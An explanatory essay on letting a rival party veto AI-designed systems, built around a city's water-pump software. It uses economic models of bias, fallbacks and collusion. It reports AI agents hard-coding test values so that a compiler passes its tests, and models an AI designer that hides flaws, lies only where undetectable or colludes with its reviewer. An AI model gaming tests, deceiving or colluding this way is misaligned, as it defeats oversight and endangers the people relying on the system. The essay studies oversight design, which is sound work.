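# Giving a Rival a Veto over AI-Designed Systems

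## What a rival's veto is and when it is needed

A rival's veto is a way to decide whether to use an AI-designed system when the people who will depend on it cannot fully check it. An AI proposes a design, and a second party whose goals partly conflict with the AI's can block it. The people affected do not have to trust either party, because a rival that would lose from a hidden flaw has its own reason to look for the flaw and block the design.

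For example, a city might want new control software for its water pumps. One company's AI writes the program, which decides minute by minute which pumps run and how hard. The program is long, and the city's engineers can follow only parts of it, so the city hands it to a competing maker of pump controls and gives that company the right to refuse it. The city installs the program unless the competitor refuses, in which case the old controller keeps running. Either way, the residents bear the harm if the water stops or a main bursts.

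Pump controls can do real damage. CyOTE's *Case Study Maroochy* (2025) recounts how a disgruntled former engineer of the firm that had installed the pumping-station controls in Maroochy, Australia, caused a significant sewage spill in 2000. AI adds further risks, and CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, warns of process models that drift over time and of bypassed safety processes.

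### The parties and their errors

The *designer* is the AI that proposes something for use, and the *artifact* is what it proposes. In the city's case the artifact is the pump program, but it could also be a device, a molecule or another AI model. The *reviewer* is the rival that may block the artifact. It can be an AI, a company or a state. Here it is the competing company, which will probably use its own AI for much of the reading. The *principal* is the people on whose behalf the arrangement runs and whose safety it should protect, in this case the residents, with the city acting for them. A *veto* is the power to stop a proposal but not to replace it, so the competitor can keep the new program out but cannot install its own product. The *fallback* is whatever happens after a veto, which for the city means the old controller.

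A reviewer can err in two directions. It can let a harmful artifact through, which is a *missed flaw*, or block a sound one, which is a *wrongful veto*. Which error to expect depends largely on *bias*, the distance between what a party wants and what the principal wants. (Speaking of what an AI "wants" need not imply an inner life; it can be shorthand for the pattern in its choices.)

The economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, work through a very simple case of a veto with a fallback, and it translates easily to pumps. Each day has a right water pressure, θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The residents' loss is the squared distance between θ and the pressure they get. The designer's program delivers θ + b, where b is the designer's bias, and the reviewer would like θ + w, where w is its own. The reviewer knows b and must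 decide before anyone knows the day's θ. Approval gives the program a free hand. Rejection fixes the pressure at 1/2 every day, which costs the residents 1/12, or about 0.083, on average. The reviewer approves when

(b − w)² ≤ 1/12 + w²

The left side is the reviewer's loss under the program, and the right side is its loss under the fallback. An unbiased reviewer (w = 0) blocks exactly the programs that serve the residents worse than the fallback does, which are those with b above about 0.29 or below about −0.29.

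Now let b be 0.3. The residents would lose 0.09 under the program, slightly more than under the fallback, so they would want a veto. A reviewer with w = 0.1, who leans the same way as the designer, would lose 0.04 under the program and 0.093 under the fallback. This reviewer approves the program, which is a missed flaw. A reviewer with w = −0.1, who leans the other way, would lose 0.16 under the program and 0.093 under the fallback, and so blocks it. But this opposed reviewer would also block a program with b = 0.25, which would give the reviewer a loss of 0.1225. That would be a wrongful veto, because the residents would lose only 0.0625 under that program. An opposed reviewer therefore protects the residents against this designer's flaws, but also blocks some programs they would have wanted.

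### When a proof makes the rival unnecessary

Some artifacts don't need a rival's veto. For example, the designer may deliver a program with a computer-checkable mathematical proof that the program meets a written specification. A small checking program can then verify every step, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why.

Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof checker, works this way. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a kernel of a few thousand lines checks each step of each proof, so nothing else, including the AI, needs to be trusted. He reports that Claude, a general-purpose AI, converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data for any input under a gigabyte. De Moura still wants some independence, arguing that a vendor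 that supplies both the AI and the checker has a conflict of interest, so the checker should be open source and under no single vendor's control.

The checker itself can be wrong. A July release note from Lean (2026) describes a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as proved, even a false one. An independent checker called nanoda did not share the bug, but the researcher Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both Lean's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Developers have fixed both bugs. The failure is embarrassing but manageable, because a checker of a few thousand lines is short enough for outsiders to read in full and to rewrite independently as a cross-check.

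The parts of a program that the proof leaves out are a harder problem. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes set an AI agent to attack the converted zlib with more than 105 million automatically generated test runs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean proof assumes is correct. The other was in the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file that declared an absurdly large size made the program run out of memory and crash.

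Much of what the city cares about lies in this unproved region. An engineer could write down, and an AI could prove, that the program never commands a pressure above a set limit. It is harder to specify and prove that the program does the residents no harm, because that depends on the age of the pipes, on demand in a heat wave and on what the operators do when an alarm sounds. It also depends on how much weight each person's harm is given; de Moura grants that the specification of a medical device or a voting system encodes values as well as logic. For a device or a molecule, a proof can cover only a mathematical model of it. Trained AI models are harder still to verify. Their behavior and capabilities, as Bergemann and colleagues put it, are byproducts of training and not explicit design choices, so there is usually no specification to check them against.

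A rival's veto is meant for cases where a flaw could do serious harm, the principal cannot find it unaided, no proof rules it out, and the designer might gain by leaving it in. Where the only worry is honest mistakes, ordinary testing often takes fewer resources and does not involve a party with its own agenda.

### How a veto differs from advice, tests and votes

In AI debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, but they only advise. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* presents a version in which a human judge answers the question. In an early prototype by OpenAI, anything the debaters tell the judge may be a lie. A judge who doesn't understand the subject well enough can side with the wrong debater. The city's competitor doesn't need to persuade anyone, because its refusal alone keeps the program out. Its veto is therefore stronger than advice, but also easier to abuse.

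A test suite is a fixed list of trials, and a capable designer can build a system specifically to pass them. De Moura gives the example of a C compiler that AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks, which contained hard-coded values that satisfied its tests but would not work in general. He concludes that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed testing strategy. A reviewer can choose its tests after seeing the artifact, and it has reason to keep searching as long as missing a flaw would hurt it more than continuing the search.

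In a vote, the party that stands to suffer can lose. If the city asked five vendors and went by the majority, three that expected to supply parts for the new system could outvote one that had found the flaw. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses the same choice between a vote and a veto for states, in considering who should approve changes to the rules built into AI chips. If k approvals out of n are enough, a state can be bound by rules it rejected. If every major state has a veto, development requires the consent of all of them, so any one of them can halt the industry.

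### Two older sources of the idea

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay written to win support for the proposed United States Constitution, Madison gave a classic statement of the idea that rivalry can stand in for good character. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and he described this as supplying "by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives". He argued that officials in each branch of government should have both the legal means and the personal motive to resist the other branches. For that reason, they should have as little say as possible in appointing officials in the other branches, and should not depend on those branches for their pay.

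Still, Madison was wary of giving the executive an absolute veto over the legislature, though it seemed the natural defense. He feared that the executive might not use it firmly enough on ordinary occasions, and that it might be "perfidiously abused" on extraordinary ones. These dangers closely resemble the missed flaw and the wrongful veto. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies his scheme to AI policy, with AI systems, people, states and enterprises as the powers that check one another.

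The other source is the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. The child who cuts does so evenly, because an uneven cut would leave her with the smaller piece. Harrington designed a state around this rule in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656). He argued that a senate that could both propose laws and choose among them could keep everything for itself, so he let the senate propose laws and gave a separate assembly the power to accept or refuse them.

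A rival's veto separates proposing from accepting, as Harrington did, but gives the power to accept to a different kind of party. Harrington's assembly was meant to be one that "can never contract any other interest than that of the whole people". The city's competitor openly has interests of its own, and the arrangement follows Madison in relying on such a party.

The cake is also an easier case than the pumps because both girls can see the slices, while the flaw in a program may be hidden. The rule also protects only the people who take part in it. The University of Northern Iowa's *Two person fair division* explains that each participant gets at least half the cake by her own valuation. The residents neither cut nor choose, and the rule doesn't prevent two participants from dividing something that belongs to someone else.

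### The four conditions

The arrangement protects the residents only if four conditions hold, none of which the cake rule requires. The reviewer must find any harmful program that would benefit the designer, must lose if that program passes, and must have no way to do better by keeping quiet. The fallback after a veto must also be safe for the residents. If all four conditions hold, the reviewer blocks the harmful program and the residents get the safe fallback. A designer that foresees the veto therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw.

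1. The reviewer loses from the harm. This is *coverage*: every harmful design that the designer would gain from also costs the reviewer something. A hidden routine that makes other firms' pumps look faulty would cost the competitor sales, but if the program saves money by letting pressure drop in one poor district, the competitor loses nothing and has no reason to object.
2. The reviewer can find the flaw. If the flaw is beyond the competitor's engineers and their AI, the program passes however much they would have wanted to stop it.
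3. The reviewer has no better *side deal*, meaning an agreement, spoken or tacit, by which designer and reviewer both gain at the principal's expense. If the designer's company can offer a share of the contract worth more than the flaw would cost the competitor, the competitor does better by approving.
4. The fallback is safe. If the old controller is about to fail, a veto only exchanges one harm for another.

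Disagreement over the third condition is sharpest when both parties are very capable AIs. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* (If Anyone Builds It) expects them to collude, while *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (AI Prospects) argues that people can arrange things so that collusion fails.

The first and last conditions are also connected, because the loss that matters for coverage is the loss compared with the fallback. In the numerical example, the reviewer with w = 0.1 lost 0.04 from the flawed program but approved it because it would have lost 0.093 under the fallback. If the competitor would also suffer from the old controller staying in place, say because its own factory draws on the same mains, it will accept flaws it would otherwise have refused.

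## Choosing a rival whose interests cover the harm

Even a company that competes hard with the designer is a poor reviewer if it would not share the harm. Suppose the designer might propose any of four pump programs. The table shows each party's gain or loss compared with keeping the old controller, which is scored as zero. One candidate for reviewer cares only about its own sales. The other's interests are exactly opposed to the designer's, so it loses whatever the designer gains. Each approves any program that does not leave it worse off.

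| Program | Designer | Residents | Sales-minded reviewer | Exactly opposed reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, no effect on the reviewer's sales | +2 | +3 | 0, approves | −2, vetoes |
| Sound, but takes some of the reviewer's service work | +2 | +3 | −1, vetoes | −2, vetoes |
| Saves money by letting pressure drop in one poor district | +3 | −4 | 0, approves | −3, vetoes |
| Makes other firms' pumps look faulty | +3 | −2 | −3, vetoes | −3, vetoes |

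The sales-minded reviewer decides correctly on only two of the four programs, since it passes the one that harms the poor district and blocks a sound one that would take work away from it. The exactly opposed reviewer catches every flaw but also blocks both sound programs. It would block anything the designer would choose to propose, so the city would get the same result by keeping the old controller, without paying for a review.

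Coverage means that R < 0 for every artifact with D > 0 and P < 0, where D, P and R are what the designer, the principal and the reviewer gain from the artifact compared with the fallback. The exactly opposed reviewer meets this condition because its R is always −D. So coverage guards against missed flaws but doesn't limit wrongful vetoes. To avoid wrongful vetoes as well, the city needs a reviewer with R ≥ 0 whenever P > 0, and neither candidate in the table qualifies.

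### How a reviewer's bias moves the line

Most reviewers fall somewhere between those two. The approval rule from Bergemann and colleagues, (b − w)² ≤ 1/12 + w², shows how much a moderate bias matters. Solving it for b gives the whole range of programs that a reviewer accepts:

w − √(1/12 + w²) ≤ b ≤ w + √(1/12 + w²)

With w = 0, the range runs from −0.289 to 0.289, as the residents would want. With w = 0.1, it runs from −0.206 to 0.406, and with w = −0.1, it runs from −0.406 to 0.206.

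Suppose the designer errs toward too much pressure, so b is positive. The reviewer with w = 0.1 is biased in the same direction and misses every flaw between 0.289 and 0.406. At the top of that range, the residents lose 0.164 instead of the 0.083 they would lose under the fallback, a difference of 0.081. The reviewer with w = −0.1 catches all of these flaws but wrongly vetoes programs with flaws between 0.206 and 0.289. At worst, the residents lose 0.041 more than they would have without the veto. In the worst case, then, a bias opposed to the designer's does about half as much harm as an equally large bias in the same direction.

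An opposed reviewer may even protect the residents better than an unbiased one if the designer can moderate its program to get it approved. A designer that would like b = 0.5 could submit a program with b = 0.289 to an unbiased reviewer, and the residents would be no better off than under the fallback. To get the opposed reviewer's approval, it would have to reduce b to 0.206, and the residents would then lose only 0.042.

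All of this depends on knowing which way the designer leans. If the program delivers too little pressure, with b = −0.35, the reviewer with w = −0.1, who seemed opposed to the designer, leans the same way and approves it. A competitor whose pumps wear out quickly at high pressure might be an excellent check on a program that pumps too hard but useless if the program pumps too little.

The model also gives a more favorable result than the payoff table in one respect. Any reviewer in it, however biased, approves a program with b = 0, because w² is always less than 1/12 + w². A reviewer with w = −1 would reject any program with b above 0.041, which is very strict but still leaves room for a sound program. Even biased reviewers approve such a program because every party in the model wants the pressure to follow the day's needs, and the fixed fallback doesn't do that. A competitor that hopes to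 win the contract itself may not share this interest and may gain simply from blocking the program.

The strongest assumption is that the reviewer sees the bias b exactly. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the reviewer might infer it by monitoring the AI's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Older economic models similarly assume that the principal knows the agent's bias. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) call that assumption unrealistic for AI systems in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, and it isn't obviously more realistic for a reviewer.

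If the reviewer is uncertain about b, with a best guess of m and variance v, its expected loss from approving is (m − w)² + v. With a standard deviation of 0.2, an unbiased reviewer approves only if m is between −0.208 and 0.208. Once the standard deviation passes 0.289, it vetoes everything, which is the right choice given what it knows. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, go further and drop the idea of a measurable bias. Their AI wants either to help or to hurt the person relying on it, who cannot tell which, and a hostile AI lies only in ways that would escape detection. They ask how much information and discretion to give such an AI to bound the damage.

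A single number for bias also works better for a program that always pumps a little too hard than for one that fails only when a rare combination of alarms occurs. For the rare failure, the reviewer's ability to search for flaws matters more than which way the reviewer is biased.

### Giving the reviewer more than a veto

Letting a biased reviewer say only yes or no seems wasteful if it sees what is wrong with a program. Bergemann and colleagues compare the veto with two stronger powers: limiting the pressures the program may command, and setting the rewards the AI running the pumps tries to maximize. Their formulas give the following average losses to the residents when the reviewer has w = 0.1.

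| Reviewer's power | Sound program (b = 0) | Biased program (b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or veto | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit the allowed pressures | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Giving the reviewer more power helps when the program is biased. The reviewer caps the pressure at 0.9, or it penalizes the AI by 0.4 for each unit of pressure, which brings the program down from θ + 0.3 to θ + 0.1. But θ + 0.1 is what the reviewer wants, not what the residents want. When the program is already sound, the same reviewer makes it worse by forbidding pressures below 0.2 or rewarding the AI for adding 0.1 every day.

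Stronger powers thus replace the designer's bias with the reviewer's, which helps only if the designer's bias is likely to be worse. In this example, some programs have the bias of 0.3 and the rest are sound. The plain veto is best for the residents if fewer than about 9% of programs are biased, limits are best between 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above 12%.

In theory, the city could avoid the problem by writing the list of reward schedules itself and letting the reviewer only choose from it. Each schedule cancels one particular bias, so the reviewer's choice reports the designer's bias. With no further incentive, a reviewer with w = 0.1 facing b = 0.3 would report 0.2, so that the program kept the extra 0.1 that the reviewer likes. To deter this, every schedule also rewards one absurdly high pressure and one absurdly low one. These rewards are just large enough that the program chooses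 an absurd pressure whenever an uncorrected bias would push its choice outside the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the absurdly high pressure is 1.6. If the reviewer reports 0.2, the program jumps to 1.6 on the 10% of days when θ is above 0.9. The reviewer's loss is then 0.030, compared with 0.010 for an honest report. The reviewer does best by reporting honestly, and the program then delivers exactly θ. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for any reviewer whose bias is below a known bound, so the city doesn't need to know the exact bias.

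An honest mistake triggers the same punishment. If a reviewer underestimates the designer's bias by 0.05, the pressure goes to 1.6 on one day in twenty, which might burst real mains. The method seems better suited to settings where the extreme outcome does little harm or can be reversed.

### When several biased parties add up to a good one

The city might find no single party with the right interests. Economists have long asked whether two badly motivated experts can do what one cannot, usually in a setting where the experts only advise. The standard starting point is Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of a single biased adviser who can say anything without penalty and whose claims cannot be checked. An adviser who wants the pressure 0.12 too high can credibly tell the city only whether the right pressure is above or below 0.26. The adviser would have an incentive to exaggerate any finer claim,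 so the city would not believe it.

Current AI models blur their advice in this way only when prompted. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the adviser's role and told each model its bias and payoffs. Most of the models announced the true state plus their bias, which a listener who knows the bias can subtract. But when the researchers told the models how many intervals the theory predicts, the reasoning models gave a theoretically correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. A city shouldn't count on the candor lasting, since the models can evidently give strategically vague advice when something prompts them to.

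In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) consider two biased experts who report one after the other. Consulting the second expert never helps if both lean the same way, but always helps if they lean in opposite ways. With opposed experts, an extended debate with a chance for rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. This supports choosing an opposed reviewer, although a reviewer with a veto communicates only by refusing.

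*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that biased advisers can be more reliable when a decision has more than one dimension. Suppose the city must set both pumping hours and a chlorine dose. An electricity supplier wants more pumping than the residents do but agrees with them about chlorine, while a chemicals supplier wants more chlorine but agrees with them about pumping. The city can believe the electricity supplier about chlorine and the chemicals supplier about pumping. Neither supplier gains by lying, because the city relies on each one only for the question on which it agrees with the residents.

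The two biases need not line up so neatly with the two questions. In an earlier version of the paper, Battaglini (1999) proves that the biases can be any size as long as they do not point along the same line. The city can then ask each expert about a combination of the two questions on which that expert has no reason to lie, but it must know the direction of each bias to find these combinations. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a small version of the idea in laboratory games and confirmed that a listener can extract more information from two senders than from one. How much more depended partly on how well a sender's interest matched the listener's on a given dimension.

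Where the artifact can be divided, the veto should cover only some of its parts. The city could let the competitor block the part of the program that controls pressure but not the part that decides who gets the service contracts. The division fails if the parts interact, for instance if the maintenance schedule determines how much pressure the pipes can bear.

### Competition and the convex hull

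*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to any number of AI providers. Its example is a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each biased toward its sponsor's drugs. No single AI shares the doctor's goals. But each drug has only one maker, so the commercial biases cancel out when the AIs' goals are averaged, leaving the goal of good treatment.

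In general, they require the user's utility to lie in or near the *convex hull* of the providers' utilities, meaning that some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility for every action and every state of the world. They prove that a user who picks the best provider after trying them all will then do almost as well, in any equilibrium, as with a perfectly aligned provider, falling short by at most 2ε. Nobody has to know the weights for this to hold.

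Suppose the residents give equal weight to safety and savings, each scored from 0 to 1. One firm weighs safety at 0.9 and savings at 0.1, and another does the reverse. The city's best offer scores 0.9 on safety and 0.1 on savings, but 0.7 on both is possible. The better offer would raise the residents' utility from 0.5 to 0.7 and the savings-minded firm's from 0.18 to 0.7, so that firm would gain by making it. Because the residents' utility is the average of the two firms' utilities, any offer that improves it must also benefit at least one firm. An outcome that leaves the residents worse off than they could be therefore cannot last.

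If both firms lean toward safety, the argument is much weaker. Suppose the second firm's weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Then no average of the two firms comes closer to the residents than the second firm alone, which can be off by 0.2. The theorem then guarantees only that the residents will do at most 0.4 worse than with an aligned provider, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Collina and colleagues also simulated small markets with up to six providers. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user never did worse than the theoretical bound and often did much better. In most cases, adding a second provider was enough to bring a significant gain. In a separate test of the convex-hull condition, they made 100 variants of a prompt and had a language model score movies with each. The best weighted average had about 71% less squared error against human ratings than the best single variant. A plain average did worse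 than the best single variant, so diversity alone does not guarantee that errors cancel when all variants are weighted equally.

The theorem does not carry over directly to a veto, because it relies on some firm being able to make a better offer, and a reviewer can only refuse. But the same condition on interests gives coverage. Suppose the residents' gain is a weighted sum of the designer's and the reviewer's:

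P = αD + βR, with α and β positive

If a program benefits the designer (D > 0) and harms the residents (P < 0), the reviewer must also lose (R < 0) and will veto it. For example, when the safety-minded firm reviews the savings-minded one, it blocks a program that lowers safety by 0.5 and raises savings by 0.3. The designer would gain 0.22, but the residents would lose 0.10 and the reviewer 0.42. The reviewer can still wrongly veto a good program. One that lowers safety by 0.1 and raises savings by 0.5 would be worth 0.20 to the residents, but the reviewer would lose 0.04 and block it.

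To choose a rival as reviewer, the city can list what the residents care about and check whether the designer or the reviewer cares about each item. If neither cares about the poor district, no weighting of their interests will reproduce the residents' interests, and competition between the two won't protect that district.

The residents also disagree among themselves. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) find in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* that competition can still serve users with different goals if each provider can tailor its AI to each user. If a provider must offer everyone the same AI, there are equilibria in which users learn almost nothing useful. A city's pump program resembles the second case because it is the same for everyone. A stronger condition, that each provider's goals are a weighted sum of the users' goals, can restore the guarantee under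 some further assumptions. This condition was harder to satisfy in tests on opinion surveys.

The equilibrium results as a whole warrant caution. Collina and colleagues assume that the providers find an equilibrium of a very complex game and that the user draws correct conclusions from what the AIs say. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which studies a single misaligned adviser, also describes broad claims about equilibria with several advisers as delicate. The coverage argument is more robust here because it requires only that the reviewer recognize its own loss and act on it.

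If the city controls the rewards of both AIs, it can use their opposition without a veto. Bergemann and colleagues consider two agents that each choose an action, with biases that lean in opposite directions and obey a known relation. The city ties each agent's reward to the difference between their actions, which reveals the two biases, and the rewards correct for them. For example, if the biases are 0.3 and −0.3, the residents' total loss is 0.18 without these rewards. Coupled rewards can bring each agent to within 0.03 of the right pressure, for a total loss of 0.0018, and adjusting the rewards can make the loss as small as the city likes.

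This method depends mainly on the known relation between the two biases. If they could vary independently, the difference between the actions would no longer identify them, and no one yet knows how best to couple rewards in that case. The city would also have to set the rewards of both AIs, which it could do for two systems it trains itself but hardly for a competing company's.

### Giving the reviewer a stake

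Where no suitable rival exists, the city can try to make one by changing what the reviewer stands to gain or lose. For the four programs in the payoff table, the city could give the sales-minded reviewer a share s of the residents' gains and losses. Any positive share makes the reviewer block the program that harms the poor district. It approves the sound program, which would reduce its service work, only if −1 + 3s ≥ 0, so its share must be at least one third. The exactly opposed reviewer would need at least two thirds, because the city has to provide a larger stake when the reviewer's interests conflict more sharply with the designer's.

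A share in the residents' benefit is hard to write into a contract because nobody can measure the benefit well. Liability for harm is more practical. Suppose the competitor must pay a quarter of any harm done by a program it approved, so that approving the harmful program costs it 1. It earns nothing from a sound program, so any doubt is a reason to veto. If a program has a 95% chance of being sound and a 5% chance of harming the poor district, the residents would gain 2.65 on average from installing it, but the competitor would veto it because approval would lose it 0.05 on average.

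A fee for each approval can correct this. The residents want the program as long as the chance of harm is below 43%, and a fee of 0.43 gives the reviewer the same threshold. The reviewer then earns 0.43 from a sound program and loses 0.57 on a harmful one, which is one seventh of what the residents gain or lose. Those stakes are enough to make it decide well but not to make it search thoroughly. Because it has only a seventh of the residents' incentive to spend money on reading the code, it may find it cheaper to approve a program it has barely read.

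Liability has other weaknesses. A company can't pay more than it owns, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over than one that would bankrupt it once. Damage that appears slowly may never be traced to the program. Liability also puts the reviewer on the designer's side after approval, because both would prefer that nobody connect the harm to the program.

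If the city pays the competitor for each serious flaw it demonstrates, the competitor has a reason to keep reading even when it expects the program to be sound. But the payment draws effort toward flaws that are easy to demonstrate. A crash is simple to reproduce, while a gradual loss of pressure in one district may take months of data to establish. If the city pays by the number of flaws, it will probably get many small ones. A large enough payment could tempt the two companies into a side deal in which they plant a flaw and split the money.

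The city could also look for a reviewer that already bears the harm, such as the insurer that pays when a main bursts. The insurer would want to prevent bursts without a special contract, and it has little interest in who sells the pumps. But it has a stake only in the losses it insures. Residents who get weak pressure for years may never file a claim, so the insurer would have no more reason than the competitor to block the program that harms them.

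## Setting the fallback and the right to propose

A reviewer's veto is weaker when the fallback would hurt the reviewer, because a designer that knows this can ask for more. The city can strengthen the reviewer by securing a better fallback or by letting the reviewer make its own proposal.

### How a bad fallback helps the designer

The standard model comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). They studied officials who put a budget to a public vote. Voters could only accept or reject it, and if they rejected it, a fallback budget fixed by law took effect. The worse the fallback was for voters, the larger the budget the officials could get approved.

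We can apply the model to the pumps by describing each outcome as the number of meters added to today's water pressure (engineers often measure pressure as the height of the column of water it can support). The residents and the reviewer both want 3 extra meters. The designer wants 10, perhaps because its company earns more when the city pumps more. Each party prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal and knows what the others want.

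If the old controller stays after a veto, the fallback is 0, which is 3 meters from the reviewer's ideal. The reviewer therefore accepts anything from 0 to 6, since nothing in that range is further from its ideal than the fallback, and the designer proposes 6. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) gives the general rule. If the fallback is q and the reviewer's ideal is p, where p is above q, the reviewer accepts anything from q to 2p − q. The designer proposes 2p − q or its own ideal, whichever is lower.

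The reviewer accepts only up to 4 with a fallback of 2, and up to 8 with a fallback of −2. With a fallback of −4, the designer gets its full 10 and the veto is worthless. In each case, the reviewer and the residents end up exactly as far from their ideal as a veto would have left them, so the designer gets the whole benefit of replacing the old system.

No vetoes occur in this model, because the designer knows the limit and stays within it. With a fallback of 0, the reviewer's power to refuse still reduces the program from 10 to 6. As Cameron and McCarty point out, an observer therefore can't infer the veto's power from the number of vetoes.

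A veto also can't improve on a fallback that already suits the designer. If the fallback were 5, the reviewer would welcome a reduction to 3, but the designer would have no reason to propose one, so the pressure would stay at 5.

Oregon's school budget votes provide evidence for the model. Officials proposed a budget, and if voters kept rejecting it, the district fell back to an amount based on its spending in 1916, which was often too little to run the schools. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) reports that the officials' threat was strongest where the fallback could not keep the schools open. In some districts, failed votes closed schools for several months. Of 111 districts that voted in 1971, 69 passed a budget on the first attempt and the other 42 passed one by the fourth.

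From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this guarantee sharply limited the officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

### Who controls the fallback

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer can't change the fallback, but a software vendor might be able to. If the designer's company also services the old controller, it could stop supplying parts. In the example, every meter of pressure the old system loses lets the designer ask for one more. The city should have someone else maintain the old controller and should keep it installed until the review is over.

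A rule that sounds strict can also make the fallback worse. Romer and Rosenthal warned about this in zero-base budgeting, in which legislators review each public program as if it had no money to start with. Legislators would not let an essential service drop to zero, so an agency could use the threat of losing all funding to get a larger budget. Likewise, if the city decided that no pump software may run without fresh approval each year, a veto would stop the pumps, so the competitor could hardly ever use it.

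### Four fallbacks for the pumps

After a veto, the city could keep the old controller, wait for a revised program, install a simpler program it has already verified, or install the reviewer's own product. The table applies the model to each option, with illustrative pressures.

| What follows a veto | Extra pressure (m) | Most the reviewer accepts (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller, in good repair | 0 | 6 |
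| Old controller, worn after a long delay | −2 | 8 |
| Simpler verified program | 2 | 4 |
| Reviewer's own program, sold at no profit | 3 | 3 |
| Reviewer's own program, sold at a profit | 3 | Nothing |

**The old controller** is the easiest choice, and the city has years of records on how it fails. Using it as the fallback gives the designer a reason to improve on it, but the reviewer would still reluctantly accept a wide range of programs.

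**A delay** lets the designer revise the program and submit it again. This doesn't help the reviewer if preferences are known and the fallback stays the same. Cameron and McCarty describe a proof by the political scientist David Primo that, under those conditions, a proposer makes the same offer however many rounds there are. If the old controller is wearing out, the fallback gets worse and delay helps the designer.

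Delay can also arise when the designer is unsure of the reviewer's limit. Suppose the reviewer might be strict, with an ideal of 2 and a limit of 4, or moderate, with an ideal of 3 and a limit of 6. By Cameron and McCarty's formula, the designer does better to ask for 6 if the chance of a strict reviewer is below one third. A moderate reviewer may then veto a program it prefers to the fallback, hoping the designer will think it is strict and propose 4 instead, and residents have to wait in the meantime.

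Some reviewers would also earn money from the delay. In US defense contracting, a company that loses the competition to continue its own contract can file a protest, which automatically stops work under the new contract and lets the company keep the work in the meantime. Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) reports a market perception, "whether true or not", that companies protest to gain time and revenue. A new law lets the Defense Department withhold up to 5% of payments from such companies. *Section 875 of the FY2026 NDAA*, a guide by the law firm Bean, Kinney & Korman, explains that this applies only to protests without any reasonable legal or factual basis.

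Many protests have a basis. The Government Accountability Office upheld 14% of the protests it decided on the merits in fiscal year 2025, and in many other cases the contracting agency took corrective action before a decision. A city should be suspicious when its reviewer profits from delay, but the reviewer may still be right about the flaw.

**A simpler verified program** might be a fixed timetable of pump speeds, with a proof that the commanded pressure never exceeds a set limit. This is probably the best fallback if the city can get one. It limits the designer to 4 meters, and if the designer can't meet that limit, the fallback leaves the residents only 1 meter from what they want. But someone has to write the simple program before the review begins, and the designer has less to gain from developing a better program.

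**The reviewer's own program** is the most dangerous of the four, because the reviewer then gains from a veto whether or not the designer's program is sound. Suppose the reviewer's product would deliver f extra meters, and the profit from selling it is worth as much to the reviewer as k meters of improvement. It approves a program delivering x only if

|x − 3| ≤ |f − 3| − k

Suppose the reviewer's product delivers 1 extra meter, 2 short of the 3 that everyone but the designer wants. With no profit from the product, the reviewer would accept programs that deliver from 1 to 5. A profit worth 1 meter narrows the range to between 2 and 4, which helps the residents because the designer can now propose at most 4 instead of 5. But once the profit is worth more than 2 meters, it exceeds anything the reviewer could gain from a better program. The reviewer then vetoes everything, even a program that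 delivers exactly 3, and the residents get 1.

A contract for new pump software would probably be worth a great deal to the competitor, so the last case is the likely one. The city could bar the reviewer from supplying the replacement for any program it vetoes. The rule would have to cover later contracts too, or the reviewer could veto a program now and bid to replace it next year.

### What a veto can't do

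Even with a good fallback, the designer decides what the reviewer votes on. Suppose the designer wants only 1 extra meter because its company pays for the electricity. It proposes 1, and the reviewer accepts because 1 is better than 0, although the reviewer and the residents want 3. A veto can restrain a designer that wants too much, but it does little when the designer offers too little. Cameron and McCarty cite Kiewiet and McCubbins's study of US federal spending, in which the president's veto was powerful for cutting budgets and much weaker for raising them.

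The right to propose can be worth more than the veto. In the earlier example, the designer wants 10 and the fallback is 0. If the roles are swapped so that the reviewer proposes and the designer can only accept or refuse, the reviewer proposes 3, and the designer accepts because 3 is closer to 10 than 0 is. The swap moves the outcome from 6 to 3. McCarty (2000), in *Proposal rights, veto rights, and political bargaining*, warns that studying either right without accounting for their interaction can lead to mistaken conclusions about its effects.

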